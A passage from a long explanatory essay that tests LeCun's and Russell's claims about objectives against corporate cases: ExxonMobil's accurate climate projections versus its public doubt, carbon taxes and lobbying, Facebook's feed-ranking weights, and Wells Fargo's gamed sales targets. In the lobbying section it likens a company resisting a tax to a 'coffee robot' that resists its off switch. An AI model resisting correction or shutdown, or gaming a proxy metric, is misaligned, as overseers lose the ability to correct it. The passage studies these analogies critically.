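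Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), checked these forecasts against the warming that followed. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers and found 16 usable temperature projections in 12 documents. Seven of these documents were internal memos from 1977 to 1985, and five were published papers from 1985 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and the other four projections came from outside researchers.

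The simplest check compares projected warming per decade with observed warming. A good climate model can fail this check, because every projection also depends on a guess about how much carbon dioxide people will emit. A second check therefore measures warming relative to the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. If a model projects 0.8°C of warming while forcing rises by 1.6 watts, it implies 3.7 × 0.8 / 1.6 = 1.85°C of warming for a doubling, which researchers can compare with the value they get from observations.

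Supran and colleagues counted a projection as accurate if it was not significantly different from the observations at the 95% confidence level. Some graphs contained separate projections for high, middle and low emissions, so the researchers also did a second count that included each graph or table only once.

| Check | Accurate, of 16 projections | Accurate, of 12 graphs and tables |
|---|---|---|
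| Warming over time | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Warming relative to forcing | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

The reported share of accurate projections, 63% to 83%, is the range of these four results. A forecast with wide error bars passes the test more easily, and the two graphs that failed the first check had no error bars. Supran and colleagues therefore also calculated a skill score, which is 100% for a perfect forecast and zero for one that does no better than assuming no warming. The 16 projections averaged 67% on warming over time, and those from the company's own models averaged 72%. A set of 18 academic and government projections averaged 69%. One 1982 projection, from a briefing Exxon marked as proprietary, scored 82% although it narrowly failed the accuracy test. The earliest, from 1977, predicted so much warming that it scored −22%.

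Exxon's scientists also estimated when human-caused warming would stand out from natural variation. Their median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, announced in 1995 that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. This is a reason to treat their account of the company's motives with care. Their involvement matters less for the temperature comparison, which uses public documents and an established method that other researchers can repeat.

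### What the company told the public

Exxon's public position, according to an internal memo of 1988, was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 1999, chief executive Lee Raymond said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Two years later, Tillerson said nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were not good enough. The company's 1982 projection had put the difference in temperature at 1.3°C.

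The scientists had also reported uncertainty, but it was about 21% either way, close to the 16% in independent projections. None of them suggested that human-caused warming might not happen. Oreskes says the company's public denial began in the late 1980s or early 1990s (Harvard Gazette, 2023). The main American oil trade association knew of the possible danger by the 1950s, so Russell's "five decades" fits how long the industry had known, but Exxon's campaign against the science started much later.

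ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, said the company's understanding developed along with that of other scientists, and that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong. According to Scientific American, he pointed to nearly 150 papers from ExxonMobil's climate research, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed. Michigan Public (2023) reports that he gave his statement before the study came out and did not address its specifics. He also said critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign.

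The reply is right that Exxon had no secret climate science that would have surprised academics, and that it published some of its best forecasts, including the one with the highest skill score. But if Exxon's scientists knew what other scientists knew, its chief executives had no good basis for calling the models speculation. Spitler's defence also does little to explain the 1988 memo, which was about what to tell the public.

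### A carbon price as a new objective

In the standard economic account, fossil-fuel companies do harm because their profits don't reflect the damage they cause to other people. Suppose a plant makes a profit of $50 on each tonne of its product and causes $80 of damage to others. The owner runs the plant, although society as a whole loses $30 a tonne. If the government charges a tax of $80 a tonne, the owner loses $30 on each tonne and shuts the plant.

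The owner still wants the highest profit, but the tax has changed which action produces it. A plant that earns 100 a tonne and causes the same damage would pay the tax and keep running, which is the right result because its output is worth more than the harm. If the first plant could remove all the damage with a filter costing 20 a tonne, it would install one and keep the remaining 30. The government doesn't have to know which plants should close and which should clean up, but it does have to set the tax high enough. A tax of 20 a tonne would leave the first plant earning 30 without a filter, so it would have no reason to change.

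LeCun had this kind of correction in mind when he said that laws form part of a company's objective. The Financial Times column carried by the NZ Herald also draws the parallel with AI, likening carbon taxes to the more flexible programs that computer scientists will need to design. A carbon price is one of the clearer examples of such a correction because the harm comes from a gas that people can measure.

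### Lobbying against the correction

A legislature has to pass the tax, and the company can try to influence the vote. Suppose the plant makes a million tonnes a year, so the tax would cost its owner 50 million in lost profit. The tax has a 60% chance of passing, and a lobbying campaign that costs 5 million would reduce that chance to 40%. The owner's expected profit is 0.4 × 50 = 20 million without the campaign and 0.6 × 50 − 5 = 25 million with it, so the campaign raises expected profit by 5 million.

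The people who suffer the damage have more at stake in total, 80 million a year. But if there are eight million of them, each loses only 10 a year, and few will spend much time or money to save that. The company may therefore outspend opponents who together have much more at stake, even if it is no cleverer than they are.

This is the same calculation the coffee robot makes, with the tax in place of the off switch. The tax cannot deter the lobbying, because the company pays it only if the lobbying fails. Something else has to restrain the company, such as limits on campaign money, a hostile press or executives who refuse to mislead people. Some lobbying is legitimate, since legislators need to know what a tax would cost and the industry often has the figures.

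US Senator James Inhofe argued in 2003 that the question of human-caused warming was "far from settled". By 2023 he had received $2.3 million in campaign contributions from oil and gas companies, including ExxonMobil, according to Supran and colleagues. The contributions don't prove that the companies bought his view, since they may have supported him because he already held it.

### Who or what kept emissions high

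Some people doubted that Oreskes could show the industry's campaigns had made a difference. She told the Harvard Gazette that the 2023 study was the "smoking gun". The study is strong evidence that the company knew one thing and said another, but it did not measure the effect on voters, laws or emissions. Russell's claim that the industry outwitted humanity requires evidence of that effect too.

The most obvious rival explanation is that consumers wanted cheap energy. A driver who buys petrol gets the whole benefit of the journey and bears a tiny share of the warming it causes, so even an informed driver has little reason to stop. Emissions since the science became widely accepted support this explanation. Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C. Yet fossil-fuel emissions rose by an average of 0.9% a year over the past decade and reached a record in 2025, according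 to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). Public ignorance cannot explain much of that rise. Earlier deception may still have contributed, because power stations last for decades and a tax in the 1990s could have prevented some from being built.

State-owned producers are also evidence against the idea that shareholder profit is the cause. Governments own most of Saudi Aramco and Coal India, and use such companies for revenue, jobs and secure energy supplies as well as profit. China, where the state owns the largest coal and oil companies, produces 32% of the world's fossil carbon dioxide, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). China also accounts for half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. State ownership evidently does not remove the damage, and a government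 can pursue both coal and its replacement. This fits Stross's view that organisations need revenue whatever their final goal.

Exxon was also divided internally. Its scientists told managers about the danger, built models and published results that contradicted what the chief executives later said. This partly supports Yudkowsky's point that companies consist of people who can object. However, the scientists' warnings and findings had little effect on the company's public statements, and journalists uncovered the internal memos only in 2015, 38 years after Black's briefing. The basic science had been public all along, so anyone could have compared it with the executives' remarks. In this case, the divergence continued even though people inside and outside the company could see it.

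The phrase "a company with a fixed objective" simplifies this record. Exxon paid for serious climate research in the early 1980s and cast doubt on such research in the 1990s, and the desire for profit can explain both. Exxon could have wanted good forecasts to plan its investments, then wanted doubt once regulation became likely. Because the desire for profit fits opposite kinds of conduct, it does little to predict which one will occur. Predicting that would also require knowing what legislators were about to do and what the executives believed.

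The simplification is partly right about Exxon's leadership. Raymond and Tillerson ran the company at different times, and both disparaged the climate models. This is some evidence that the job and its incentives mattered as well as each man's own views, though companies may also promote people who already hold the prevailing view. Russell's picture is more convincing as an account of this pressure on executives than as a claim that one machine planned and won a contest against everyone else. Whether a company is intelligent enough to be called "superintelligent" is a separate question.

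### Prices, lawsuits and emissions in 2026

Governments have begun to price carbon, as economists recommend. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 carbon pricing policies now cover just over 29% of greenhouse gas emissions. Some are taxes, and others are trading systems in which companies need a permit for each tonne they emit and can buy and sell permits. The average price is nearly $21 a tonne, which according to Zawya is double the $10 of 2016. India, Japan and Vietnam are among the countries with new schemes.

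LeCun wanted objectives that people can change when problems appear, but a later government can repeal the laws that make those changes. Carbon-tax revenue fell by 20% in 2025, largely because Canada ended its federal fuel charge that April, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen*. Carbon prices in Europe and Central Asia, meanwhile, average $68 a tonne.

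American cities and states have sued instead. A company that expects to pay damages for deception has less reason to deceive, so damages can work somewhat like a tax. The results so far are mixed. Exxon won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future* lists nine states and dozens of municipalities that have sued for damages, and reports that state courts dismissed the cases of Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey. But in Oregon, a judge has let Multnomah County pursue a $51 billion claim over a 2021 heatwave in which 69 of its residents died. She treated the case as one about deception rather than the pollution itself, according to Oregon Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge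 allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*.

A case from Boulder, Colorado, may decide many of the others. The city and county sued Exxon and the Canadian company Suncor in 2018, and eight years later the case has not reached trial. The companies deny wrongdoing and argue that federal law bars the claims, and the Trump administration supports them. At the Supreme Court hearing on 5 October 2026, Justice Elena Kagan compared the case to earlier suits against tobacco and opioid companies, while Justice Brett Kavanaugh stressed that pollution across state lines is a federal matter (CBS News, *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*). One justice has withdrawn, and a 4–4 tie would let the case proceed. The ruling was still pending on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée,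 Christensen and Paul, 2026) reported that two federal courts had recently struck down a New York law on liability for emissions.

Even a victory for Boulder might not reduce emissions much. Its lawyer told the justices that, under the deception claim, the companies could keep producing whatever "the market will bear" once consumers have proper information. The lawsuits would correct what companies say and make them pay for some of the harm, but drivers would have the same reason to buy petrol as before.

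Fossil-fuel emissions are likely to fall by 0.4% in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, the first annual drop since the pandemic year of 2020. The Global Carbon Project attributes the drop to solar and wind power and to the conflict with Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. The higher price temporarily reduced oil use, which a carbon tax is meant to do permanently. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the project's researchers, expects emissions to rebound when the oil tensions end. Total emissions, which include deforestation and peat fires, are still rising, to 43.3 billion tonnes. At that rate, the world will use up the remaining 150 billion tonnes of its carbon budget for 1.5°C of warming in about three and a half years.

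The correction time depends on the starting date. It is 49 years from Black's briefing in 1977 to 2026, and 31 years from the IPCC's announcement in 1995. Both figures are minimums, because most emissions have no price and no lasting decline has begun. ExxonMobil's public statements changed sooner. According to Supran and colleagues, the company claimed until at least the early 2010s, about 25 years after the 1988 memo, that science could not separate human from natural causes. By 2023 Spitler was describing the company as "committed to being part of the solution".

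For most of this time, economists knew how to write the better objective, and governments had the legal power to impose it. The delay came from the difficulty of getting enough governments to act against the wishes of producers and many consumers. An engineer can add a penalty to an AI system's objective without a legislative vote, which is the advantage LeCun claimed for machines. But the engineer works for a company, and if the penalty makes the system less profitable, the company has the same reason to resist it as the plant's owner.

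## Facebook's news feed and the goals it was given

Facebook's engineers could change the objective of the news feed, the personalised list of posts on each user's home screen, without waiting for a legislature. The company had already dropped clicks and time spent as goals. LeCun cited this as proof that companies repair mistakes in their objectives, while Russell cited it as proof that they make them. In 2021, two years after the debate, the former employee Frances Haugen released a large collection of the company's internal research, which records what happened when staff asked for corrections.

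### How the feed turns predictions into a score

In an engineering post, Facebook (2021) describes how the ranking works. When someone opens the app, the system gathers the posts that friends, groups and pages have shared since the last visit, along with older ones the person has not seen. A simple model cuts these to about 500. For each remaining post, neural networks predict how likely this person is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

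score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (comment weight × chance of a comment) + …

A last pass adjusts the order so that, for example, several videos don't appear in a row. The networks learn the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights, which are therefore the closest thing the feed has to a written objective.

Suppose the system is comparing a friend's holiday photo with an angry political post. It predicts a 40% chance that the user will like the photo, a 1.2% chance of a comment and no chance of an angry reaction. For the political post, it predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a comment and a 3% chance of an angry reaction. A like is always worth one point in this example.

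| Comment weight | Angry-reaction weight | Photo's score | Political post's score | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.40 + 0.012 = 0.412 | 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.27 | Photo |
| 30 | 5 | 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 | 0.10 + 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.85 | Political post |
| 30 | 0 | 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76 | 0.10 + 0.60 = 0.70 | Photo |

The political post overtakes the photo once a comment is worth about 19 likes, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. Removing the points for anger puts the photo back on top. The probabilities here are invented, but Facebook did value a significant comment at 30 likes and an emoji reaction at five. The real formula had many more terms and also depended on whether the people interacting were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

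### From clicks to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook ranked posts using clicks, likes, comments and shares, among which clicks were easy to exploit. *News Feed FYI* (El-Arini and Tang, 2014) explained that headlines that withheld information drew many clicks, so the system showed them to more people. When Facebook asked users, they preferred informative headlines 80% of the time. The company began to measure how long people stayed away after following a link, because someone who came straight back had probably found nothing worth reading. It also checked whether people who clicked then liked or discussed the article.

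A year later, engineers added the time people spent on a post within the feed. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, gave the example of serious news, which people may want to read without wanting to "like" it. Because a slow connection can also keep a post on the screen, they compared the time a person spent on one post with the time spent on others. Facebook then added a prediction of how long someone would read an article after clicking, excluding loading time and limiting the advantage of long articles (*More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing*, 2016). Up to this point, the history fits LeCun's account well, since engineers found a fault in one proxy and added another to make up for it.

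Facebook made a larger change in January 2018. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), the head of the news feed, announced that it would favour posts that start conversations, especially among friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more from it. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) reported that the time people spent there was already falling by the end of the month.

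Facebook also had a commercial reason. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that people were liking, commenting and resharing less in late 2017, and that the company quickly drew up a new metric that December, "meaningful social interactions" or MSI. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the internal documents, adds that the company feared users might eventually leave. MSI gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or message. In tests that August, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people who used Facebook each day.

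Facebook had accepted that users would spend less time on the site in exchange for more activity. Zuckerberg's stated concern for well-being may have been sincere, and the research supported it. But the new metric counted interactions, so a furious argument between strangers could score many points.

### What the staff found

Problems appeared within months. In repeated Facebook surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained that the feed rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its news videos and articles on self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed's traffic had dropped by 13%, which gave Peretti his own reasons to object, but Facebook's data scientists reached a similar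 conclusion, that the heavy weight on reshares amplified angry voices. They also found that users considered posts from close connections more meaningful, but they thought the harm outweighed this benefit.

Political parties changed what they published. In April 2019, Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. A party may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for its tone, and Facebook's spokesman pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. But the researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India, which makes the Polish one harder to dismiss.

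Facebook was sometimes slow to act, as the history of its emoji reactions shows. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, describes a staff member's early warning that extra points for reactions could favour controversial posts and spam. From 2017, Facebook counted each "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry" as five likes. It cut this to four in 2018. In 2019, its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or low-quality news. Staff proposed lower weights for the riskier emojis, but at the last minute the company dropped a plan to apply them worldwide.

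In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. Staff had requested this correction for more than a year. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not measurably fall.

Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* fairly objects that the Post made it sound as if Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when all the new emojis had the same weight. Anger was also the rarest reaction, with 429 million clicks a week against 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, angry reactions would have earned about 2 billion points a week and "love" about 55 billion. The angry emoji cannot have dominated the feed as a whole, but it could still have pushed up the particular posts that attracted it. That is enough to explain the improvement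 when Facebook removed its weight.

In another case, managers refused a fix because it might reduce engagement. The ranking gave extra points to posts likely to collect comments and shares as they passed from user to user. Tests showed that reducing these points limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for political and health information in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the work, proposed extending the change, Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to her memo, would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

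Some corrections failed for technical reasons. Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its score, and scores were usually a few hundred points. In 2019, a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Even after its score was halved, such a post could still appear at the top of the feed. The engineers had direct control of the formula, as LeCun said, but they did not always know what their changes would do.

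Facebook could also act quickly in an emergency. It had weighted live video at up to 600 times the normal value to encourage people to use it, which had helped several low-quality videos spread. Immediately after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook capped the weight at 60.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since disclosed more about the feed. *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) announced that the company would publish most of the signals it uses to rank posts from people's own networks. The current list, in Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, dates from June 2026 and still includes the average time spent on each post and the total time spent viewing the feed. This does not refute LeCun, because the system can use time spent to predict whether someone will scroll past a post without trying to increase that time. But Meta still describes the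 aim as finding content that people are "most likely to engage with", and the list does not show how much weight each signal gets.

### What experiments on feeds have found

Facebook's internal studies measured what people saw and how publishers responded, but did not establish whether the feed changed voters' opinions. Academics working with Meta tested this during the 2020 US presidential election by altering the feeds of consenting users at random and surveying them.

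In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) switched some of about 23,000 Facebook users to a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook. They saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political polarisation did not measurably change. The same team removed reshared posts from other users' feeds, which reduced the political news they saw and their knowledge of the news, again without a detectable effect on polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut users' exposure to like-minded sources by about a third and found no significant effect on eight measures of political attitudes.

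These results count against the claim that Facebook's ranking was a main cause of polarisation in the short run. But three months during a bitter campaign may be too short to undo years of use. Facebook also introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison group did not see quite the usual feed. And the experiments could not test the effect that the Polish party described. If parties write angrier posts because the ranking rewards them, users with a chronological feed see angrier posts too.

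Experiments on other platforms have compared what people engage with and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, had about 800 Twitter users rate posts that the algorithm had chosen for them and the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm's political posts contained more anger and hostility to the other side, and users did not prefer them. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may also have shown people more from their own side, so stated preferences may be an imperfect proxy too.

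Hostile posts can also change people's feelings. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues used a browser extension to move such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) for ten days in 2024. Users who saw fewer hostile posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and users who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The effect on each person was small, but the experiment was short, and the researchers did not show how long the effect would last.

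*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, describes a seven-week experiment with nearly 5,000 American users in 2023. People who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more active and moved towards conservative positions on some issues. Switching the algorithm off did not produce the opposite change. One explanation is that users had started following conservative activists the algorithm showed them, and kept seeing their posts after it was switched off. If so, the 2020 experiments could have missed an earlier effect, because they mostly removed features that people had used for years. But hostility between the parties did not change significantly in the X experiment, and Facebook may have had a different effect from X.

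The X results show that ranking can shift some political views. None of the experiments shows the more specific effect Russell warned of, in which a system manipulates its users' preferences to raise its own score.

### Verdicts and settlements

Court cases against Facebook and Instagram have mostly concerned harm to children, and lawyers have challenged features such as autoplay and endless scrolling as well as the ranking of posts. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July. The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people.

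A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta the same month over harm to children's mental health (Morris, *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*). Judge Bryan Biedscheid then ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance (TechSpot, *Meta's child-safety failures will cost it another $567 million*, 2026). He ordered the company to block under-18s after 90 hours a month (MediaPost, *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, 2026). That allows about three hours a day, so it will affect only heavy users, but it directly limits how far Meta can pursue their attention.

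Meta ended a larger trial on 26 August by settling with 47 states. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the company also agreed to stronger child-safety measures. Other reports put the total at up to $18 billion. Morris says Meta will pay this over ten years, and that $5.3 billion of it depends on TikTok and YouTube making similar agreements. The full sum would come to $1.8 billion a year, about 2% of Facebook's 2020 revenue. Florida refused to sign, calling the payments "peanuts".

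The biggest penalty, $25 billion, had little to do with ranking. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay it in October because Facebook had misled people about privacy and content moderation. The case arose from the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica's use of data from about 87 million profiles. Jurors rejected the state's claim that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*. The state had argued that only a sum large enough to affect the share price would change the company's conduct. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, though the company was also due to publish its earnings that day. Meta plans to appeal.

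The companies have since settled several cases with individual teenagers, and about 9,800 personal-injury cases are pending against the four largest social media companies. On 17 November, a Meta shareholder sued Zuckerberg and other leaders, alleging that they put profit before children's safety (Berg, 2026, *Meta Brass Put Pay Over Kids, Investor Says, Citing $17B Deal*). The shareholder cites the $17 billion settlement, so one of Meta's owners is now complaining about the cost of the harm.

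These cases establish less about the feed than the sums might suggest, because the Los Angeles verdict concerned one person and a settlement does not require a court to decide whether the allegations are true. They show that outsiders can impose costs and some design changes on Meta, though it took years. New Mexico filed its privacy suit in 2021 and won the penalty five years later.

### How the record bears on LeCun's and Russell's claims

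LeCun was right that changing a machine's objective can be quick and effective. Facebook improved its feed without a law or a lawsuit when it set the weight on angry reactions to zero. A fine could not have changed the ranking so precisely, because it leaves the company to decide what to change.

He was too confident that the company would make such changes whenever bad effects appeared. The staff had evidence against the angry reaction in 2019 but didn't remove its points until September 2020. For comments and shares on political posts, about three years passed between the first complaints and the wider tests in 2021. During that time, engineers knew how to make at least some corrections but lacked permission to make them everywhere.

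Russell's explanation fits this delay better. Zuckerberg treated a loss of MSI as a reason to refuse a safer ranking, so the company's interest in engagement limited what the engineers could change. But "fixed objective" describes Facebook too simply. The company accepted a fall in time spent, repeatedly changed its ranking weights and gave up some engagement signals on political posts. It was much more willing to change how it measured engagement than to accept a lower total.

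Russell also said that the public could not switch the system off. The public has gained some control since 2019, because users can now choose a chronological feed and a court has limited teenagers' hours. The default feed still runs on weights that Meta sets and does not publish.

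## Wells Fargo's sales targets and the limits of contracts

The American bank Wells Fargo gave a sales target to employees, whereas Facebook gave its engagement target to a program. The employees could see what they were doing to customers to meet the target, and they could object. Their record helps show how far human understanding makes up for a bad objective.

### The cross-sell target

From 1998, Wells Fargo focused on selling more products to existing customers, a strategy it called cross-selling. It told investors that it sold people only what they needed, and published the average number of accounts and products per household as a sign of success. The Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, a 2020 settlement in which the bank admitted the facts, describes how cross-selling worked in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches.

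The division's leaders raised their sales plans nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people there thought the goals were far too high to reach by selling products customers wanted. Managers judged staff by the number of products they sold, and many employees believed they would lose their jobs if they fell short. Thousands of them cheated, a practice people at the bank called "gaming". They forged signatures and opened accounts in customers' names without telling them.

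The bank credited a sale only if it met certain conditions, but employees found ways to meet them. A new account had to contain money, so they moved some from the customer's existing account. An online banking profile required an active debit card, so they made up a PIN to activate one. A bill-payment account counted only after a payment, so they asked customers to make a token one. Some employees also replaced customers' phone numbers and email addresses, in part to keep the bank from reaching those customers for satisfaction surveys, which corrupted a second measure of how well the bank served people.

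The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016) gives Wells Fargo's own estimate that employees opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. These are counts of suspicious cases from May 2011 to July 2015, so they include some genuine accounts and leave out earlier years. Wells Fargo later admitted to millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products between 2002 and 2016.

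About 85,000 of the suspicious deposit accounts had incurred fees, which came to roughly $2 million, or $24 each. That was very little money for a bank of this size. The fake accounts mattered more because they raised the number of products per household, which investors watched. In 2013, that number rose by 0.11 to a record. The bank had started to count accounts for sending money abroad, which added 0.04, and the rest of the rise came from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

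### Who knew, and what they did

Leaders of the Community Bank began to learn of the cheating in 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado. An internal investigator called the cheating a "growing plague" in 2004. By 2012, regional executives were regularly telling the head of the division that the goals were too high and encouraged misconduct. That October, the division's risk officer asked a colleague why the head was drawing up a plan they knew was unattainable. The colleague replied that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

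The division's leaders later developed a better proxy, which counted only the products customers used. They found that up to a tenth of the products in the published figure had been idle for a year. They never released the new figure, partly because they feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

Employees had complained throughout. In 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator, brought charges against five former executives. Its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* alleged that complaints to the bank's ethics line rose every year from 2006 to 2014, and that one employee wrote to two executives in 2012 that the goals had reached the "must cheat to achieve" level. These are allegations, but they fit the facts Wells Fargo admitted.

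The bank mostly responded by punishing individuals. Between 2011 and 2016, it referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation and dismissed over 5,300, almost all of them from branches. But employees also feared dismissal for missing their goals, and the OCC alleged that the bank was better at detecting missed goals than cheating. If missing the goal carried a 30% chance of dismissal and cheating only 3%, an employee who wanted to keep her job would cheat, even though the bank punished both.

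The Wells Fargo case fits poorly with Yudkowsky's view that the people in a company restrain it. Many employees objected, but their complaints reached executives who had a stake in the sales figures, including the head of the division, whose pay partly depended on them. The division's leaders told the board that the cause was individual misconduct, and gave the OCC's examiners a misleadingly mild account in 2015.

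### The penalties and the growth cap

Wells Fargo settled with its regulators and the city of Los Angeles in September 2016. According to the CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2016), it agreed to pay penalties of $100 million to the CFPB, $35 million to the OCC and $50 million to Los Angeles. The public first learned the scale of the cheating from the settlements, and the bank's market value fell by about $7.8 billion. The bank abolished its sales goals in October.

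Wells Fargo therefore took about 14 years to correct the problem, from the Fort Collins dismissals to the end of the sales goals. The bank dropped the goals within weeks of public exposure, after years of complaints had failed to end them. The remedy was simple, which supports LeCun's view that changing an objective directly works better than punishing people for the conduct it produces, but the executives who could have changed the goals earlier refused to do so.

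In 2020 the bank paid a further $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations, including $500 million for investors (Department of Justice, *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*). John Stumpf, the former chief executive, accepted a ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty, on top of the roughly $70 million in pay that he had forfeited or returned (RegReport, *Former Wells Fargo CEO, others face a combined $58.5 million in fines*, 2020). The OCC (2023) also banned Carrie Tolstedt, who had led the Community Bank, and fined her $17 million. It sought $2 million from the chief auditor, David Julian, in 2020 but settled for $100,000 (OCC, 2025).

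The Federal Reserve used a different kind of sanction. Its *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank could not grow beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance and controls. Orrick's *Federal Reserve blocks national bank's growth* (2018) puts that limit at $1.95 trillion in assets. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. The Federal Reserve (2025) lifted the cap after more than seven years, once outside reviewers and its own staff had assessed the bank's changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

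A growth cap costs a company more each year it stays in place, while a fine costs the same however slowly the company reforms. The cap therefore gives the company a continuing reason to satisfy the regulator. A government could similarly limit how widely an AI developer deploys its systems until outsiders accept its controls. The cap on Wells Fargo did not end the sales goals, which the bank had abolished more than a year earlier.

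### Paying for one task out of two

Wells Fargo wanted its employees to sell accounts and to give customers honest advice, but it rewarded them mainly for selling accounts. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this kind of job in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides her effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. If she finds an hour of one task no harder than an hour of another, and the employer pays for only one of them, she puts all her effort into that one.

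Suppose a bank employee has ten hours to divide between opening accounts and giving honest advice, and doesn't mind which she does. An account is useful only if it suits the customer, so we can model the value of her day as the hours she spends on accounts multiplied by the hours she spends on advice. The best split is then five hours each. The bank asks for this split and can choose how to pay her.

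| How the bank pays her | Hours on accounts | Hours on advice | Her pay | Value of the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a day | 5 | 5 | $200 | 25 |
| $200 plus $1 per hour on accounts | 10 | 0 | $210 | 0 |
| $200 plus $1 per hour on either task | 5 | 5 | $210 | 25 |

A banker on a flat wage loses nothing by following the bank's request to give customers honest advice. If the bank pays a bonus only for opening accounts, each hour she spends on advice costs her a dollar in bonuses, so she gives none. Even a one-cent bonus would have this effect. Paying the same bonus for both tasks would solve the problem, but the bank would have to measure honest advice, which is difficult. If it can't, it can treat the two tasks equally only by paying no bonus for either.

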